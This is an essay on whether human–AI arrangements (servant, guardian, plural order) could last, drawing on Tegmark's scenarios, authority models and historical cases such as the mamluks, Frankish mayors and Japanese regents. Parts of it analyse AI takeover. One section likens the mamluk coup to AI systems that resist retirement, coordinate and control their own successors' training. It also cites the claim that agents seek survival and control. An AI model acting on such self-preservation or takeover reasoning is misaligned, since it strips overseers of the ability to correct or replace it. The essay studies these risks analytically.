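# How long arrangements between humans and advanced AI could last, and what they tend to turn into

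## Kinds of human–AI arrangement and what it means for one to last

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outdo people at nearly all mental work, including designing better AI. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, he argued, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes this condition in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

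Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals give weight to what humans want. Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, a transcript of Tegmark's 2018 TED talk, uses an extinction to explain why alignment matters. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they hated them. Tegmark argues that to avoid the rhinos' position, people need machines that understand, adopt and retain human goals. Retaining them is the hard part over centuries, since an AI that shares human goals when first switched on may lose them in a later redesign.

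If people build such systems, they will live with them on some terms. Here, an arrangement is a lasting division of authority and resources between humans and AI systems.

### Servants, guardians and plural orders

In a servant arrangement, AI systems carry out human instructions and humans keep the final say. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes advanced systems of this kind, which would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity" and would be mostly specialised, without much autonomy.

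Tegmark's book opens with a fictional story about an AI servant. A secret team inside a company, the Omegas, runs an AI nicknamed Prometheus on computers with no internet connection, and Prometheus can only send messages and documents to a machine that the team controls. The smaller programs it writes for paid work run inside a sealed, simulated computer. The team wipes that computer's memory after each transcription job so that the program cannot learn from one job to the next. The Omegas would like to sell computer games, but a game needs full access to the customer's hardware, and they fear that Prometheus could use one to break out. This confinement costs them money, because they give up games and most other software, a market of hundreds of billions of dollars, and make animated films instead. The story illustrates a master's incentive to loosen a servant's confinement, since the master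 can calculate the gain from each loosening but can only guess at the risk.

In a guardian arrangement, an AI holds power over humans in order to protect them, within a stated mandate. For example, an AI might control the locks of every laboratory able to synthesise a virus. It could shut any of them immediately and no government could overrule it, but it would have no say in anything else. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed something much broader. He told a Las Vegas conference that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He therefore thinks developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like a mother's care for her baby. TechCentral.ie quotes him contrasting this with a servant arrangement, saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire", but "you can't fire your mother".

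Hinton chose the image because a mother and her baby offer a model of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. The TechCentral.ie column objects that the metaphor is sexist and treats care as feminine. The metaphor also doesn't show how the arrangement would last, because a baby controls its mother only through her caring and has no way to hold her to it if she stops. The gap between parent and child closes as the child grows up, whereas the gap between humans and a self-improving AI would widen. Because nobody can fire the guardian, no group can take over a good mandate for its own ends, but nobody can correct the mandate if it is mistaken.

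In a plural order, several human and AI parties hold power under common rules, and none can overrule all the others. For example, an elected human board could run an electricity grid together with three AI systems from rival developers. Any change to the rules would need the agreement of the board and two of the systems, each party could inspect the others' records, and a court would settle disputes. Such an order depends on no party gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this as having an effective countermeasure to every move that opponents could make. In that paper's multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside factors prevent every AI from gaining this advantage, but later changes in the balance of power could still produce a singleton, a single agent whose dominance the others can hardly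 overturn.

### Tegmark's scenarios

*Life 3.0* has an early list of twelve such futures in its chapter "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes each in a sentence or two. In seven of them, people go on living alongside advanced AI or other new kinds of mind. These seven match the three arrangements roughly as follows.

| Scenario | How people live | Closest arrangement |
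|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth | Servant |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Guardian |
| Protector god | A hidden AI steers events while people keep a feeling of control | Guardian |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as far as it must to prevent another superintelligence | Guardian with a narrow mandate |
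| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | A guardian's power without a guardian's purpose |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Plural order |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without private property, on a guaranteed income | Plural order, but with no superintelligence in it |

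In two of the other five, AI replaces humanity, by force in "conquerors" and gently in "descendants". In the remaining three, nobody ever builds a superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself first.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, Tegmark is exploring these possibilities without predicting any of them. The guide also reports his view that the enslaved god may be unstable because it could break out, although he believes that some AI researchers aim for this scenario by default. He considers the egalitarian utopia inherently unstable because it may yield a superintelligence anyway. In his TED talk, Tegmark adds that the enslaved god could also go wrong because absolute power corrupts the people who control it. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI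 Development* (2026), which still uses his list, likewise describes the enslaved god as carrying out the wishes of human elites.

The libertarian utopia has a similar weakness. Superintelligences could take humans' property by force or persuade them to sign it away in contracts that no human fully understands. Of the seven arrangements, only the gatekeeper is designed to prevent change, and it has a serious drawback because, in Conn's summary, it holds back technological progress forever.

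### Three things that can last

Conn's summaries describe settled worlds and leave open whether one could turn into another. Answering that requires defining what it means for an arrangement to survive. There are at least three possible tests: whether the names and offices remain, whether the real distribution of power stays the same, and whether the weaker side still benefits.

A figurehead monarchy keeps its form after the monarch has lost control. The king still opens parliament and signs its laws, but ministers decide what the laws contain. The protector god is a figurehead arrangement for the whole human species, in which people keep their institutions and their sense of being in charge while the AI arranges the outcomes. The benefit to people can also disappear without any formal change. The benevolent dictator and the zookeeper hold the same power over the same people and differ only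 in what they do for them, so one could become the other without any office changing hands or any constitution being amended.

The age of an institution is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement has lasted. If a country's ministers still sign every order but sign whatever the AI systems draft, the servant arrangement there could have ended decades ago. Humans might also lose the final say and go on living well for a long time, in which case the servant arrangement would have failed without disaster for the humans.

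### The ball and the ground

An equilibrium is a state that stays as it is unless something disturbs it. A ball can be in equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, on a flat plain or on top of a ridge, but these equilibria differ in stability. After a small nudge, the ball in the bowl rolls back to the bottom, the ball on the plain comes to rest in a new place, and the ball on the ridge rolls away.

An attractor is an arrangement that others tend to turn into and that restores itself after small disturbances, as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. A knife-edge is a balance that the slightest disturbance upsets, like a ball on a ridge that a nudge sends down one side or the other. Drift is a change from one arrangement to another through a series of steps that people need not have chosen as a whole. It is like the movement of a ball on a plain, which stays where the last push left it, so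 many small pushes can carry it a long way even if each had its own purpose. If the plain slopes even a little, the pushes add up faster.

An attractor need not be pleasant. A tyranny may restore itself after a revolt as reliably as a good constitution does after a scandal. A large enough shock can also push a system out of any attractor. Lock-in, a state of the world that is very likely to persist for a very long time, would need an attractor that could withstand any shock that is likely to come.

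Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, expresses a picture of this kind in equations. Chakraborty rejects the servant as a model for living with AI, arguing that Asimov's laws of robotics and similar rules presume a fixed hierarchy, while present systems learn, adapt and shape the people who use them. The paper instead proposes mutualism, a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other, supervised by institutions. In the model, humans and AI systems supply each other's needs on physical, psychological and social layers, conflict damages the relationship, and governance stabilises it. Chakraborty derives conditions under which the model has only one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point. In the simulations, well-governed mutualism scores high on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination. Too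 little or too much governance can lead to domination, a lasting state of little benefit, or stunted development.

These results hold for Chakraborty's equations, which assume, among other things, that humans and AI need each other. Whether a superintelligence would keep needing anything from humans is the point in dispute.

### Authority, leverage and promises

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they hardly control, and the board may in turn follow its top executives. The two separate because of unequal information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but a boss who knows little about the matter will approve the proposal for fear of picking something worse.

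Their model puts this into a formula. The boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with E. The subordinate learns enough with probability e. If the boss's favourite project goes ahead, she earns B; if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, she can expect only αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

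E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The subordinate gets his way when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. By the same formula, checking a little more is worth (1 − αe)·B to her, before subtracting the effort it takes. If α = 0.9, extra checking is worth 0.55B to her when the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 0.145B when he is informed 95 per cent of the time. A sensible boss therefore checks less as her subordinate becomes more competent or as his interests come closer to hers, and real authority passes to him even though she has given up no right and made no mistake.

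If humans are the boss and AI systems are the subordinate, the model has an awkward implication for the servant arrangement. Better alignment makes an AI safer to rely on, which gives humans less reason to keep the knowledge they would need to overrule it. The model also depends on the subordinate giving way when the boss steps in, as human employees usually do.

When a party might not give way, it matters what leverage the other has, meaning what it can withhold or what losses it can impose. Workers can withhold their labour, and humans today can withhold electricity, chips and legal permission from AI systems. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* argues that a superintelligence would have little cause to fight humans over resources, because it could get computing equipment and energy elsewhere, probably more easily in outer space. This may be a reason to expect less conflict, as the paper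 argues, but it would also leave humans with nothing to withhold from the AI.

When one party's leverage shrinks over time, the party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Even if the promise is sincere, nothing will hold that party or its successors to it later, and the other side knows this from the start. This is a commitment problem, which political scientists and economists study with models of bargaining.

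*Eigenism* (2026) proposes that reputation could replace enforcement. An AI that discards humans once they are weak shows other AIs that it keeps its commitments only while the balance of power suits it. Every leading AI model is eventually overtaken by a newer one, so each has reason to distrust such a partner. This argument holds only if AI systems treat another AI's conduct toward humans as evidence of how it would treat them. They might instead see humans as a separate case, much as people who keep their word to other people seldom feel they owe anything to cattle.

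### A moving balance, and the use of history

AI keeps growing more capable relative to humans, so terms that suit today's balance may not suit tomorrow's. Even if no one tries to change an arrangement, it may lose its ability to recover from small disturbances, or reach a point where they grow. Growth in capability might stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nearly all important technologies have been invented, but an arrangement would first have to survive until then. The question is whether any division of power between humans and AI can keep restoring itself as capabilities change, and if none can, which arrangement the others turn into.

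We have no direct evidence, because no one has observed a superintelligence sharing a world with people. But history has many examples of rulers who depended on servants more capable than themselves, weak states that accepted protectors, and rival communities that governed together. Biology has partnerships between species that are far older than any state. In such cases, we can trace how authority moved, who could have stopped it, and whether the weaker side was still better off at the end.

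These cases cannot serve as a forecast for AI, because human rivals are near equals in intelligence, they die, and they cannot copy themselves. The well-known cases are also a skewed sample, since chronicles are more likely to record a palace coup than a century of uneventful service. Only a mechanism can carry over from a past case, and only if the conditions it needs are also present with AI. Approval without understanding requires only a gap in knowledge, so a wider gap should make it stronger. But a general's wish to leave the throne to his son may have no counterpart in a machine. Comparisons with biological partnerships need the same care. *Eigenism* takes coral as its model for humans and AI, because coral gives its algae a stable home and gets energy from them, but neither coral nor algae can redesign itself to do without the other.

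## Slave soldiers who took the throne of Egypt

A ruler who distrusts his own nobles can try to build an army of men who depend only on him. Muslim rulers did this for centuries with mamluks (Arabic for "one owned"), slaves they bought young and trained for war. In 1250 a group of these soldiers killed the sultan of Egypt, and men recruited in the same way ruled the country until 1517. Their masters had planned for loyalty at every stage, so their case is a hard test of whether an arrangement between master and servant can last.

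### Buying loyalty

The Abbasid caliphs in Iraq came to rely on slave soldiers in the ninth century. Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that by then the descendants of the Arab conquerors had largely merged with the local population, and the caliphs could not count on support from any region. An imported slave owed his position to the man who had bought him, so in theory he had no reason to serve anyone else.

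Ibn Khaldun, a North African historian who arrived in Egypt in 1382, described how the country's slave soldiers, called mamluks, were bought and trained. Merchants brought boys from Turkic tribes in batches. Government buyers inspected the boys and paid more than they were worth, believing that a high price would strengthen the boys' loyalty. In the barracks the boys received good treatment, studied the Qur'an until they knew it well, and then learned archery, fencing, riding and the use of the lance. Once they were ready to die for their masters, the masters doubled their pay and enlarged their land grants. Owners freed them at the end of training, so a grown mamluk was legally a free Muslim who owed his whole career to a former master.

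Land grants gave the state its strongest control over commanders. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) describes the grant, or iqta, as a temporary right to the revenue of certain villages, which the state could revoke. A commander's grant might cover one to ten villages. He lived in Cairo, far from his villages, and the state moved holders from plot to plot, so he had little chance to build a local following. He couldn't leave the grant to his sons. He couldn't make them mamluks either, because recruits had to be foreign-born slaves and his sons were freeborn Muslims. Many sons joined an auxiliary force with poorer grants, and others became scholars or clerics. As long as these rules held, no commander could found a noble house to rival the sultan's.

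But the isolation also had an effect the masters hadn't wanted. Petry argues that competitive training and separation from civilians taught mamluks to despise the population, and to fear it because they were a small minority. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste, entitled to a large share of the state's revenue in return for protecting it. They also remained loyal to each other, though the masters had cut their other competing loyalties.

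### The coup of 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan from 1240 to 1249, belonged to the Ayyubid dynasty that Saladin had founded. His relatives in Syria were quarrelling and his army in Cairo had split along ethnic lines, so he bought a thousand or more Qipchaq Turks from the steppe as a bodyguard. Several units lived in a garrison on the Nile and took the name Bahriyya, "of the river".

In 1249 Louis IX of France landed a crusading army in the Nile Delta and occupied the port of Damietta. Sultan al-Salih died during the campaign. His widow Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, concealed his death with the help of a few senior men and governed in his name while the heir travelled to Egypt. Mamluk units defeated the crusaders and captured Louis. The regiment had saved the country, and its officers had seen the government run for months without a living sultan.

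The heir, Turanshah, arrived from upper Mesopotamia with his own trusted men and made it clear that he would give them the posts held by his father's officers. The officers killed him on 2 May 1250. This was a simple commitment problem. The officers had lost al-Salih's favour when he died, and Turanshah could hardly have reassured them even if he had wanted to, because he could keep an officer on and still dismiss him later.

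At first the officers looked for someone else to put on the throne. They considered an Ayyubid prince from Syria, then chose Shajar al-Durr, who had granted the Bahriyya valuable land. Rival units insisted on a legitimate member of the Ayyubid dynasty. Aybak, a senior mamluk, then became sultan jointly with al-Ashraf Musa, an Ayyubid child included only for his ancestry. Aybak also married Shajar al-Durr.

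This settlement didn't last either. An assassin killed Aybak in 1257, and Shajar al-Durr died violently within the week. Another officer, Qutuz, governed through Aybak's adolescent son and then deposed him. In September 1260 Qutuz defeated a Mongol force at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. On the way home, a group of officers disappointed with their rewards murdered him. They proclaimed one of their group, Baybars, sultan, but swore loyalty only after he acknowledged their rights as his peers.

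### Former slaves who bought slaves

Under Baybars and his successors, the original masters were gone and the mamluks controlled their own replacement, using nearly all of the same methods. Sultans and commanders bought boys, trained them, freed them and promoted them. In principle, only men who had come through this process could hold military or political power.

Individual sultans were insecure. About fifty reigned in 267 years, and a new sultan usually pushed out his predecessor's men to make room for his own. Some sultans passed the throne to their sons, and descendants of Qalawun held it for most of the century after 1279, though often as children whom the senior officers controlled. Coups kept replacing the sultan but hardly ever brought in anyone from outside the system, so rule by former slaves behaved like an attractor.

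The regime was also what Blaydes calls a self-undermining equilibrium, one whose own rules slowly destroy the conditions it needs. Commanders couldn't leave their grants to their sons, so they looked for another way to provide for them. A mamluk could hand his grant back to the army office, buy the land from the treasury as private property, and turn it into a religious endowment with his descendants as hereditary administrators. The state found endowments much harder to confiscate than private property. Each endowment benefited the family that set it up but left less land to fund the army.

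Blaydes measured the change by comparing land surveys from 1376 and 1480. The total area of villages listed purely as endowments grew from 76,345 to 161,645 feddans (a feddan was then about 0.64 hectares). The area of villages with at least some endowed land grew from 143,052 to 806,312 feddans. She argues that the loss of revenue left the regime exposed to the Ottoman army that conquered it in 1517.

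How much land the army lost is less certain, because the surveys do not show how land was split within mixed villages. The total area of villages with some iqta land barely changed, from 834,203 feddans to 822,975. Land under the treasury and a new bureau for paying the sultan's own troops, which stayed with the state, also rose from under 4,000 feddans to more than 460,000. Other shocks contributed, including the plague and the loss of the spice trade to the Portuguese. Still, the spread of endowments is a good example of drift, since no mamluk set out to weaken the army.

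### Did slave armies shorten reigns?

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) looks for a pattern beyond Egypt by comparing how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings increasingly outlasted Muslim sultans after that. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on landholding nobles, who could bargain with them and restrain them. Sultans with imported soldiers had less need to bargain with local notables, so no comparable restraint developed.

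A small game in the *Online Appendix for “The Feudal Revolution and Europe’s Rise”* shows how restraint could make a throne safer. Soldiers hold a share γ of the land whatever the sovereign does, and a revolt succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the soldiers divide everything, and if it fails, they lose what they had. Unless the sovereign shares the rest with them, revolt pays whenever

π > γ.

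Blaydes and Chaney call this condition the "mamluk cutoff". If a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, soldiers who hold 5 per cent of the land will revolt, but nobles who hold 40 per cent will not. The sovereign could prevent revolt by sharing the land equally with every soldier, but in a large army that would leave him almost nothing, so he prefers to risk a revolt.

The sovereign doesn't gain by giving the soldiers land either. With π at 0.3, a sovereign whose soldiers own nothing keeps 0.7 of the country's output on average, since he keeps everything if the revolt fails. If he gives them 30 per cent of the land, he keeps the same 0.7 for certain. A ruler who cares only about his average income this year therefore has no reason to give up the land. The game leaves out longer-term calculation, which might change his mind.

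Blaydes and Chaney took reigns from standard handbooks of dynasties and estimated the gap in reign length between Western Europe and the Islamic world century by century. In the appendix, they apply the same method to the chance that a ruler lost his throne to conquest or overthrow, using 1,574 rulers. In the 700s this chance was 14 percentage points higher in Western Europe than in the Islamic world. By the 1100s it was 21 points lower, and in the 1400s 35 points lower, although the last figure has a standard error of 16 points. They also tested Japan and found a break in the trend of reign lengths around 1142, roughly when feudal institutions emerged there. The break was significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

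These are correlations, and rulers were not randomly assigned their armies. The measure of deposition also includes foreign conquest, so a ruler overthrown by a Mongol invasion counts the same as one murdered by his palace guard. In *Storm from the Steppes*, Smith (2025) proposes a rival explanation using data on more than 300 Eurasian dynasties between 1000 and 1799. Rulers averaged just over 15 years on the throne where a son normally succeeded his father, compared with about 6 elsewhere. Smith argues that father-to-son succession survived mainly in places sheltered from the cavalry armies of Inner Asia, because realms closer to the steppe needed proven commanders as rulers, and customs that let rivals fight for the throne were better at producing them.

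If Smith is right, exposure to this kind of warfare could explain much of the difference that Blaydes and Chaney attribute to mamluks. The two accounts are compatible, and neither contains evidence that slave soldiers made rulers more secure.

### The guardianship dilemma

Al-Salih needed soldiers good enough to beat Louis, and soldiers that good could also overthrow his son. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to seize it. Weakening the army makes a coup less likely but leaves the state more vulnerable to foreign attack.

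*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that the usual reasoning is flawed. Soldiers who overthrow the government inherit its enemies, so before rebelling they have to consider whether they could defeat both. A stronger foreign threat therefore makes the throne less attractive, and an army may be most loyal when that threat has forced the ruler to make it most powerful. The paper also cites two statistical studies that found coups less likely during wars and even during international crises.

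Events in Egypt fit this argument fairly well. The officers killed Turanshah after they had captured Louis, and killed Qutuz after they had beaten the Mongols. But Qutuz deposed the boy sultan while a Mongol invasion was looming, and cited the danger as his justification. A foreign threat may also only postpone a coup, because the army comes out of a victory stronger and with less to fear. A ruler also often learns how serious the threat is from his own soldiers, who have an interest in what he believes.

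Credible power-sharing may also keep a ruler's soldiers from overthrowing him. Meng and Paine observe in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are usually very durable. A rebel leader has to delegate to his commanders during a long war, and this shared history makes his later promises to them believable. Turanshah had no such history with his father's officers, but Baybars had fought beside the men he promised to treat as peers, and he reigned for seventeen years.

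### Masters who won control back

Turkish guards had done something similar four centuries earlier at Samarra, the Abbasid capital north of Baghdad. In 861 they murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, who had begun to move against their commanders, and many people suspected one of his sons of involvement. For the next nine years troops installed and removed caliphs. Then the prince al-Muwaffaq, who had good relations with the Turkish officers, took command of the army and restored much of the dynasty's authority.

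The Ottoman sultans recovered control more violently. Their Janissaries were an infantry corps that officials originally recruited by taking boys from Christian families and converting them to Islam. In 1622 Janissaries killed Osman II, who was believed to be planning to replace them, and in 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had started a new army on European lines. Mahmud II, who came to the throne in 1808, prepared for eighteen years by putting loyal men into senior posts, winning over religious leaders and strengthening the artillery. When the Janissaries rebelled in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks in Istanbul. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps.

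Mahmud could do this because he had another force to use against the Janissaries. They were also no longer indispensable. Many had taken up trades and enrolled their sons in the corps, and they had become much less effective against European armies. Turanshah had no comparable force when he threatened his father's officers within weeks of their victory.

### Would an AI workforce behave like mamluks?

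The coup of 1250 resembles a familiar scenario of AI takeover. A state creates an artificial class of servants, trains it intensively for loyalty and comes to depend on it. The servants obey until a crisis, then seize power together and take over the process that produces new servants, as an AI might if it could run and copy itself without human help. To do this, they only need to be better at their work than anyone else and able to act together, not superhumanly intelligent. On this view, the Ayyubids aligned their slave soldiers with one sultan, but that loyalty did not transfer to his successor.

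AI systems would most resemble the slave soldiers if they were indispensable. If they did most of a state's work and humans had kept no means of doing it themselves, the humans would be in Turanshah's position. Mahmud's remedy was a second force, but here that force would probably have to be another AI, which raises the guardianship dilemma again.

It is less clear that AI systems would have the mamluks' group identity. Copies of one model have more in common than two mamluks raised in the same barracks, since the copies share all their training. But the mamluks' solidarity also came from years of living together among people they feared, and their factions still regularly killed one another. Two copies of a model might work against each other if they had opposing instructions.

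Fear of a purge also prompted the officers to murder Turanshah. Developers routinely retire AI models, but this would be a comparable threat only to a system that cared about its own survival or about goals that its replacement might drop. If Geoffrey Hinton is right in predicting that capable agents will want to stay alive, many would care. Such a system might behave well for years, as the Bahriyya did under al-Salih, so a good record would be weak evidence of how it would react to being replaced. Training AI to be loyal to an office instead of a person would avoid the problem that arose when the sultan died, but whoever captured the office would then also control the AI.

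An AI workforce could be harder to dislodge than the mamluks in two respects. The mamluks gained full control of their own recruitment only after their coup, whereas AI systems that design and train their successors could have that control before taking power, with their owners' approval. The mamluk regime also decayed partly because fathers diverted the state's resources to provide for their sons. An AI without heirs would have no reason to do this, so its rule might not decay in the same way.

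The mamluks had a reason to keep Egyptians alive and working after they took power. They lived on the taxes of Egyptian peasants, and even a harsh commander lost income if his villages emptied. An AI that could run its own farms, mines and power stations would not have that reason. So although Ibn Khaldun credited the mamluks with saving Islam in Egypt from the Mongols, their rule is weak evidence that people would fare well after losing control of an AI.

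## Palace ministers and regents in Francia and Japan

The mamluk officers broke with their master in a single day by killing him, but ministers in the Frankish kingdom and Japan gained control of the government over generations, largely by doing work the ruler had handed to them. A Frankish minister eventually deposed his king and took the crown. In Japan one powerful house after another governed in the emperor's name, and the same dynasty still holds the throne.

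### From household manager to king

From the late fifth century the Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, whose lands covered most of modern France and reached into Germany and the Low Countries. Royal brothers often divided these lands, and each court had a mayor of the palace, who at first managed the king's household. The job gave him control over who saw the king and a large say in who received royal land and offices. He gained the most power when the king was a child, because he could then govern in the king's name for years.

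The post also became a family possession. Pepin I, who died in 640, was mayor in the eastern kingdom, Austrasia, and passed the title to his heirs, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. His son Grimoald had to remove a rival before taking office.

When King Sigibert III died, probably in 656, Grimoald cut off the long hair that marked the king's small son Dagobert as a Merovingian, sent the boy to Ireland with a bishop, and made his own son king. Moisl, in *Flodibor rex Francorum*, follows a chronology in which Grimoald's son reigned under a Merovingian name, Childebert. Nobles in the western kingdom of Neustria objected, and their king, Clovis II, had Grimoald tried and executed. Childebert reigned until 662, and Dagobert returned from Ireland in the 670s to become king. Grimoald was strong enough as mayor to exile the heir, but he still had to present his own son as a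 member of the old dynasty.

Grimoald's relatives waited almost a century before trying again, and they grew far stronger in the meantime. From 687 they dominated the office of mayor throughout the kingdom. Charles Martel, who held it until 741, granted his followers land he had taken from the crown, the Church and his own family. The textbook *A New Foundation* explains that in return they had to equip themselves and follow him to war whenever he called. Even the soldiers who lived on former crown land depended on the mayor for their livelihood.

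Charles also decided who was king. During a civil war in 717, he installed his own Merovingian king to oppose the one his enemies supported. When Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles named no successor. He had the army and the land but did not take the throne himself, and he governed without a king for the last four years of his life.

His sons Pepin and Carloman filled the throne again in 743 with Childeric III, a Merovingian about whom almost nothing is known. The historian Thomas Hodgkin, in a text on the website Elfinspell, suggests that the brothers wanted a better claim to the obedience of Aquitaine and Bavaria, whose dukes could regard a mayor as their equal but had a long-standing duty to a king. Carloman retired to a monastery in 747. Within five years Pepin had made himself king and sent Childeric to a monastery too.

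### Einhard and the winners' version

Einhard, a courtier of Pepin's son Charlemagne, wrote the most famous description of the last Merovingians. *The Life of Charlemagne* portrays a king with long hair and a beard whose title carried no power. He owned one country estate with a small income, rode to the yearly assembly in an ox-cart, and gave ambassadors answers that the mayor had dictated. If this is accurate, Childeric had almost no power or wealth for Pepin to take.

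But Einhard was partial to Charlemagne. His preface calls Charlemagne his foster-father and admits that he would seem ungrateful if he failed to praise him. He also wrote more than sixty years after Childeric's removal and made at least one mistake. He says Pope Stephen ordered it, but court annals name Stephen's predecessor, Zacharias. In the version translated in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Annals of Lorsch* (1905), Pepin sent two churchmen to ask Zacharias about kings who had the title but no real authority. The pope answered that it was better for the man who held the power to have the title too, and an archbishop then anointed Pepin with holy oil at Soissons.

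Historians now doubt much of this story. Costambeys, Innes and MacLean (2014), in *The creation of Carolingian kingship to 800*, instead use legal documents to place the takeover between 20 June 751, when one calls Pepin mayor, and 1 March 752, when another calls him king. They argue that the Frankish narratives probably date from after Pepin's death in 768, when his sons needed their father's coup to look proper. Papal records from around the time of the takeover don't mention the embassy. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, goes further and questions whether the pope had any part in the events of 751.

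The conduct of Pepin's own family is also evidence against Einhard's picture. After six years without a king, Pepin and Carloman found one, which they would have had no reason to do if the royal title had been worthless. A king could still secure obedience that the mayors could not, which is also why Pepin wanted the title.

The Church's help is easier to trace from 753, when Pope Stephen travelled to Francia to ask for protection against the Lombards, who threatened Rome. After Pepin promised it, Stephen anointed him and his two sons. If the sceptics are right about 751, the pope was blessing a usurper who had already taken the throne, in return for military protection.

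### Japan's regents and their regents

Japan's emperors claimed descent from the sun goddess, and from the ninth century the Fujiwara family governed by marrying into that line. A Fujiwara minister married his daughter to an emperor, her household raised their son, and when the boy took the throne, his grandfather served as regent. Fujiwara no Yoshifusa became regent this way in 858, when his eight-year-old grandson became emperor. The most successful Fujiwara, Michinaga, who died in the 1020s, married four daughters to emperors, and three of his grandsons took the throne.

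The dynasty began to bypass the regents in the late eleventh century. Emperor Shirakawa abdicated in 1086 in favour of his young son and went on governing from retirement until he died in 1129. As the reigning emperor's father, and later his grandfather, he had the kind of family authority the Fujiwara had used. The Fujiwara kept the title of regent but lost much of its power.

Warriors took over next. Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war in 1185 and built a military government at Kamakura, far from the court in Kyoto, and the emperor made him shogun in 1192. He died in 1199, leaving young sons, and his widow's family, the Hojo, made themselves regents to the shogun. After an assassin killed the last of Yoritomo's sons in 1219, they brought in a Fujiwara infant as the next shogun, and later they used imperial princes. The Hojo repeatedly sent shoguns back to Kyoto once they had grown up and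 started to attract followers.

The Hojo regents then lost power in the same way. In 1256 Hojo Tokiyori handed the regency to a relative but kept control as head of the family's main line, so the regent became his deputy. The last head of the line, Takatoki, inherited as a child, and a family retainer named Nagasaki Takasuke acquired much of his power. By the late 1320s Japan had an emperor in Kyoto, a shogun who held his title from the emperor, a regent who acted for the shogun, a family head who directed the regent, and a retainer who often decided for the family head.

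A regent can end up with a regent of his own because a family can pass on an office but not the ability to do the job. Sooner or later the office goes to a child, an invalid or a man with no interest in government, and somebody has to act for him. The deputy learns the business and appoints his own people, so he knows more than the holder by the time the holder is ready to take charge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, real authority shifts to the person who knows more. If the deputy makes his own post hereditary, his heirs can lose power to a deputy in the same way.

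Each level also had a reason to keep the one above it. The Hojo governed as regents to the shogun, and the shogun held his title from the emperor, so a Hojo who abolished either office would have undermined his own. They could still be ruthless towards the men who held these offices. When the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the Hojo in 1221, they defeated his forces, exiled him and replaced the reigning emperor, but they chose the new one from the same dynasty.

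### Why only one house took the crown

The Church gave Pepin a source of legitimacy other than descent, since a churchman could anoint a king who had no royal ancestors. A Japanese minister had no obvious equivalent, because religious approval in Japan itself depended on imperial descent. One case comes close. In 769 supporters of Dokyo, a Buddhist monk and favourite of the reigning empress, reported an oracle from a major shrine saying that the country would be at peace if he became emperor. An official went to check and returned with a second oracle, which confined the throne to the imperial line. The empress died the next year and Dokyo went into exile.

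By marrying their daughters to emperors, the Fujiwara gained much of what a usurper would want. A regent whose grandson was emperor already had a descendant on the throne, and deposing the boy would have put that at risk. The Frankish mayors had no such tie to their kings. Merovingians often married women of low birth, and Clovis II, who had Grimoald executed, was married to a former slave.

Open usurpation also gives every rival a respectable reason to attack, as Grimoald found when the Neustrians came after him. By 751 Pepin's family had beaten the other Frankish houses, so he had more to fear from his relatives than from outsiders. The Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Annales Regni Francorum*, a Latin text of the court annals, records that in 748 his half-brother Grifo seized Bavaria. Pepin captured him and gave him twelve counties, but Grifo fled again, this time to the duke of Aquitaine.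 Any son of Charles Martel, including Grifo, could claim to be mayor, and Pepin rose above that office by becoming king.

These three explanations overlap, and two countries are too few to separate them. The source of legitimacy seems the most important to me only if I ignore timing, because Charles Martel could have turned to the Church in 737 and did not.

 The papacy was not yet desperate for Frankish soldiers then, and a blessing is easier to get from someone who needs an army.

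### Replacement or a permanent figurehead

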